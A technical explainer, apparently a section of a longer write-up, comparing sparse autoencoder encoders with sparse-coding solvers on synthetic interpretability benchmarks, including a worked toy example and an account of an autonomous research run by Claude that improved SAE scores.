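Most of the search methods start with a set of latent outputs, often all zero, and repeatedly adjust them. At each step, the solver subtracts the outputs' reconstruction from the activation to get the residual. It raises the output of each latent whose direction points along the residual and lowers the output of each latent whose direction points against it. It then subtracts a small fixed amount from every output and sets negative ones to zero, which keeps the code sparse. The outputs settle after a hundred or so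 steps. Because the residual depends on all the latents, a latent's output falls when others already explain the activation.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues compared four methods on data with 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features present on each input:

- an ordinary SAE with a one-pass encoder
- an SAE with a multilayer encoder, which has an extra layer of hidden units before the outputs
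- sparse coding, which has no encoder, and solves for the outputs on each input while it learns the directions
- an SAE with inference-time optimisation, which trains as usual but uses a solver in place of its encoder afterwards

The comparison had three conditions, which differed in how much of the right answer the methods received. The scores are strength correlations for the outputs and the analogous correlation for the directions.

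| What the method received | Accuracy of the outputs | Accuracy of the directions |
|---|---|---|
| True strengths on the training inputs | Widest multilayer encoder about 0.1 above the SAE, at roughly 0.6 | Not tested |
| True directions, as a fixed decoder | Solver best, at roughly 0.75; multilayer encoder nearly 10% above the SAE | Correct by construction |
| Neither | Sparse coding more than 10% above the other three, which were close together | Sparse coding and the multilayer encoder about 10% above the SAE |

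In the first condition, both encoders learned from the correct answers, so the difference comes from the encoders themselves. In the second, a solver given perfect directions found better outputs than any of the trained encoders.

In the third condition, the one SAE users face, the solver gained almost nothing when it used the SAE's own learned directions. Sparse coding did better, but it had used its solver throughout training and had also learned better directions.

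Even the best scores are far below 1, perhaps partly because ReLU latents can't output the negative strengths in these data. So the scores are more useful for ranking the methods than for judging how close each came to a perfect code.

The ranking held in other settings. Sparse coding beat the SAE for nearly every number of features and dimensions that O'Neill and colleagues tried, and by a wider margin where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. The multilayer encoder did about as well as the SAE overall. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, 20 features present, and the true strengths supplied, its lead over the SAE was slightly larger than on the small problem.

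None of these scores measures whether latents fire when their features are active. The sparse coding solver left many outputs tiny but above zero, and in one set of experiments every latent was active on every input. At a cut-off of zero, those codes would have a precision of 3/16 and a recall of 1, for a pooled F1 of 0.32, even if their strength correlations were excellent. O'Neill and colleagues therefore counted an output as active only if it exceeded a chosen threshold. At each L0, sparse coding then had a higher strength correlation than the SAE, which suggests more accurate firing but doesn't measure it.

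O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge limitations in the comparison. Their SAEs used plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, so the experiments don't show whether TopK or JumpReLU would have narrowed the gap. Their solver was also basic. A standard dictionary-learning program, which solves the L1 problem with an older algorithm called least angle regression, did considerably better on both outputs and directions than all the methods they implemented themselves.

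### Swapping a solver into a trained SAE

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran similar tests on larger problems. A FISTA solver given the true directions recovered nearly perfect codes once there were enough dimensions. The SAEs improved with more dimensions too, but their strength correlations levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

This gap could come from the SAEs' encoders, their decoder directions or both. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with a solver called FISTA. The scores barely changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA, which alternates between solving for the outputs and updating the directions, scored between 0.75 and 0.95. They concluded that the directions limit the scores, because a solver can't find the right features if it has the wrong directions.

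With 100 features, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to about 0.98 with 1,000. But its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, while FISTA with the true directions stayed at 0.95 or above. Neither DL-FISTA nor the SAEs learned good directions at 5,000 features.

The TopK SAE was an exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. When FISTA used those directions, it scored about 0.87 even on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. The SAE's own encoder seems to have done much worse, since only about half of its firings were correct and its strength correlation was 0.35 to 0.45 in the paper's experiments on training-set size. The paper's description of the 0.87 is ambiguous, but a later experiment starts from the same score with a solver running on the TopK decoder. If this reading is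 right, the TopK encoder was the bottleneck at that size, and replacing it with a solver recovered most of the lost performance.

The other SAEs were a weak test of the claim about dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained them with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than the 0.1 they used for FISTA. In the smaller experiments, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs fired about 90% of their latents on each input, although only a tenth of the features were present. Such weak sparsity puts little pressure on an SAE to learn one feature per latent. They varied FISTA's penalty on the frozen decoders, which raised the score at 5,000 features from about 0.25 to at most 0.4, but they didn't retrain the SAEs with stronger penalties.

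### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, a solver given the true directions beat the trained encoders, and a solver given an L1-trained SAE's own directions gained little. O'Neill and colleagues emphasised the first result and blamed the encoder, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues emphasised the second and blamed the dictionary.

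Replacing the encoder after training can't fully separate the two explanations, because wrong firings during training produce wrong directions, which remain after a solver replaces the encoder. The third condition in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this, since methods with stronger encoders during training generally learned better directions. A better test would use a solver throughout training, as DL-FISTA and sparse coding do. Both beat the SAEs on problems of moderate size.

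Differences in the data explain some of the remaining gap between the studies. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule of thumb, 16 features with 3 active at a time need about 10 dimensions, but O'Neill and colleagues used 8. With only 8 dimensions, even a solver given the true directions might make mistakes, so its score of roughly 0.75 is consistent with the near-perfect recovery in the later study.

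Interference was also strong in both studies. With random directions, the typical interference in a latent's raw score was about half the size of a typical signal in O'Neill and colleagues' data, and nearly the size of one in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments with 100 features. In SynthSAEBench it is less than a quarter. One-pass encoders have more trouble when interference is stronger, so the two studies probably overstate how much a solver would help on data like SynthSAEBench, where one-pass probes already reach an F1 of 0.974.

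The studies also tested generalisation differently. O'Neill and colleagues drew their training and test inputs in the same way, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues held some combinations of features out of training. In a toy experiment with three features in two dimensions, adding a layer of 256 hidden units to the encoder made the SAE's outputs nearly perfect on the combinations in the training data. But the SAE assigned every input with the one unseen combination to a combination it had seen. A solver with the right directions doesn't have this problem, because it has no learned encoder that could memorise the training combinations.

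### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

A solver looks for a sparse code that reconstructs the activation, and that code may not be the true one. In the three-feature example, the activation on $d_1 + d_2$ is (1, 1). An L1 penalty favours explaining it as 0.25 of $d_1$ and 1.25 of $d_3$, because the true code has a larger total strength.

Matching pursuit, one of the designs in SynthSAEBench, makes a similar mistake in a different way. It repeatedly picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, sets its output to that dot product and subtracts its contribution. On (1, 1), the three dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so it picks latent 3 first. The residual is then (0.16, −0.12), so it next picks latent 1, with an output of 0.16. Latent 2 never fires, even though its feature is present.

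The table compares both methods with the JumpReLU SAE from the opening section, whose threshold is 0.9. All three use exactly the true directions.

| Encoder | Outputs on d1 + d2 | Explained variance, all five inputs | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, one pass | 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Matching pursuit, two picks | 0.16, 0, 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Solver with a very small L1 penalty | 0.25, 0, 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

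The two stronger encoders reconstruct the activations almost perfectly but fire less accurately than the weak one. Features overlap much more in this example than in realistic data, so it shows only that a stronger encoder can fire less accurately.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern in trained SAEs when they varied the number of dimensions in SynthSAEBench from 256 to 1,536. They kept the number of features fixed, so fewer dimensions meant more overlap. As overlap increased, matching pursuit's explained variance rose even though its F1 and direction score dropped. Explained variance fell for every other design.

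Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without learning the features. A search over thousands of directions can fit a low-dimensional activation well by choosing whichever happen to line up with it. By a rough calculation, if matching pursuit picked 25 directions per input from 4,096 random ones unrelated to any feature, they would account for about 15% of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, about a quarter in 768 and more than half in 256.

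They also suggest that this explains why simple one-pass encoders are so hard to beat. But matching pursuit never goes back to correct an earlier pick, a weakness that other strong encoders lack. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with two features whose strengths are 1 and 0.5 and whose directions have a cosine of 0.4. The first pick absorbs part of the second feature, so its output is 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the second pick then gets only 0.42. A solver that adjusts all outputs together would find 1 and 0.5, apart from the small shrinkage its penalty causes. Poor results for matching pursuit therefore don't show that every strong encoder will overfit.

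### One refinement step

The best evidence that a stronger encoder can help on SynthSAEBench is an informal experiment described in Chanin's post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026). Chanin asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to improve SAEs on the benchmark. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, tested it and wrote a report, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. Mean F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the linear probes. The direction score rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

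Claude's main change to the encoder came from *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, which trains a network to imitate the steps of a solver. Claude's version adds a single step to a BatchTopK SAE. It computes the raw scores $s$ and the outputs $f$ as usual, and then corrects the scores using the residual:

$$r = a - b_{\text{dec}} - W_{\text{dec}} f, \qquad s' = s + 0.3\, W_{\text{enc}}\, r .$$

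BatchTopK then picks the final outputs from the corrected scores $s'$. If two latents both fire for the same evidence, the reconstruction overshoots, the residual points against them, and their scores drop. The amortisation-gap theorem doesn't apply to this encoder because it makes more than one pass.

In the three-feature example, the correction step fixes the error on $d_2$ but not the one on $d_1 + d_2$. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.9, latent 3 wrongly fires on $d_2$ with an output of 0.8, alongside latent 2. Together they reconstruct the activation (0, 1) as (0.48, 1.64). The correction lowers latent 3's score to 0.56, below the threshold, and latent 2's only to 0.81, so latent 2 fires alone. On $d_1 + d_2$, the corrected scores for latents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.66 and 0.98, so latent 3 still fires and latent 2 stops firing.

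The refinement step is responsible for only part of the improvement in F1. Chanin credits it with a few percentage points and lists four other changes, all to training:

- L0 starts high and falls to its target during training.
- The inner groups of the matryoshka SAE no longer affect one another's latents, except through the outermost group.
- The SAE sorts its latents by firing frequency before assigning them to groups.
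- The loss gives slightly more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, which helped only a little.

The post doesn't report how much each change contributes on its own, so we can't tell from it how much of the old gap between SAEs and probes was due to the encoder.

Using more than three refinement steps, or extra learned parameters for each step, raised explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well. This matches the result for matching pursuit. Because this encoder, unlike matching pursuit, can reverse its early choices, its result also supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's worry about overfitting.

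Chanin also suspects that Claude tuned the SAE too closely to one benchmark. One reader pointed out that automated searches try so many ideas that some score well by luck. Scores on SynthSAEBench vary little between random starts, so the bigger risk is probably that the settings suit this benchmark's particular frequencies, overlaps and hierarchy. Chanin planned to check this by testing the same SAE on planted data with other properties.

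### Removing wrong firings afterwards

Another reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark from a search that also used Claude. This method leaves the encoder alone and removes latents after they have fired. For each active latent $j$, it asks how much of the activation is left for that latent to explain once all the others have contributed:

$$\text{score}_j = w_j \cdot \Big(a - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{k \ne j} f_k\, w_k\Big) .$$

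If the score is below a cut-off, the method sets the latent's output to zero. The calculation takes one extra pass, and the method removed about a third of the active latents.

The table applies both methods to the three-feature example with a threshold of 0.7 and a pruning cut-off of 0.1.

| Input | Latents that fire, one pass | After one refinement step | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | none | none |
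| d1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| d3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d1 + d2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| **Mean F1** | **0.77** | **0.78** | **0.89** |

After pruning, latent 3 fires only on $d_3$, which no encoder row and threshold could achieve. However, latent 2 no longer fires on $d_1 + d_2$, because pruning checks all the latents at once and latent 3's wrong firing already accounts for more than all of $d_2$. Raising the threshold to 0.9 without pruning gives the same mean F1, so in this example pruning changes which errors occur but isn't clearly better.

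The F1 of 0.989 is higher than the probes' 0.974, which is possible because a probe applies one threshold to one weighted sum, whereas a latent's pruned output also depends on which other latents fired. If nearly all the firings left after pruning were correct, about a third of the original firings must have been wrong, and the encoder must already have fired almost every time its features appeared. The encoder would then mainly need a way to reject false firings, which a comparison with the other active latents can do with little compute.

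This result comes from a comment on a forum post, supported by a report that Claude wrote. The commenter had not tested the method on language models.

### Results on language models

Evidence from real models is weaker, because nobody can score firing against the true features. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on the activations of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents. They scored 500 latents from each method by automated interpretation, using GPT-4o. The median F1 of GPT-4o's predictions was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and a per-input solver. They suspect that poor training held the solver back. As the earlier test with random weights showed, latents can score well on this measure without tracking a feature that the model uses.

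Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2b. Classifiers trained on its outputs were 95.8% accurate on average, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for classifiers trained directly on the activations. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, but it also learned its own directions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the solver. The classifiers could also weight every output, so their accuracy hides wrong firings.

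Chanin's refinement step has not clearly helped SAEs trained on language models. At a strength of 0.3, which worked on SynthSAEBench, it seemed to break them. At lower strengths, he couldn't distinguish its effect from noise in the benchmarks, and he estimates that properly testing a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

### Accurate firing with inaccurate directions

The latents of Chanin's improved SAE fire almost exactly when their true features are active, with a mean F1 of 0.97, but the SAE's direction score is only 0.84.

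The size of the SAE explains most of this. To find the best direction score a perfect encoder could give, Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the features' true activities. The score was only about 0.87. The improved SAE falls 0.16 short of 1, and about 0.13 of that would therefore remain even if every latent fired perfectly.

The cause is probably hedging, which can occur without any encoder error. In SynthSAEBench, the features without a latent are mostly the rarest ones, and many are children of features that do have a latent.

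Suppose "dog" has a latent but four breeds of dog don't, and each breed is present on a fifth of the inputs that contain a dog, at the same strength. If the five directions are perpendicular, the best decoder direction for the "dog" latent is

$$d_{\text{dog}} + 0.2\,(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4) ,$$

where $d_1$ to $d_4$ now stand for the four breeds. Its cosine with the true "dog" direction is $1/\sqrt{1.16}$, or 0.93. The latent fires whenever a dog is present and never otherwise, so its F1 is 1.

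Replacing the learned directions with the planted ones would raise the direction score to 1 without changing when any latent fires, but it would worsen reconstruction. Further training would then push the directions back towards the mixtures. Chanin doubts that an SAE with 4,096 latents can get much above 0.87 on this benchmark unless researchers change the reconstruction loss.

Chanin expected hedging to make narrow SAEs fire less accurately and was surprised that they could match the probes. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so the encoder row of the "dog" latent can stay close to the best row for detecting dogs while its decoder direction includes the breeds. The latent would therefore work well for finding texts about dogs, but adding its direction to a model's activations would also add a little of each of the four breeds.
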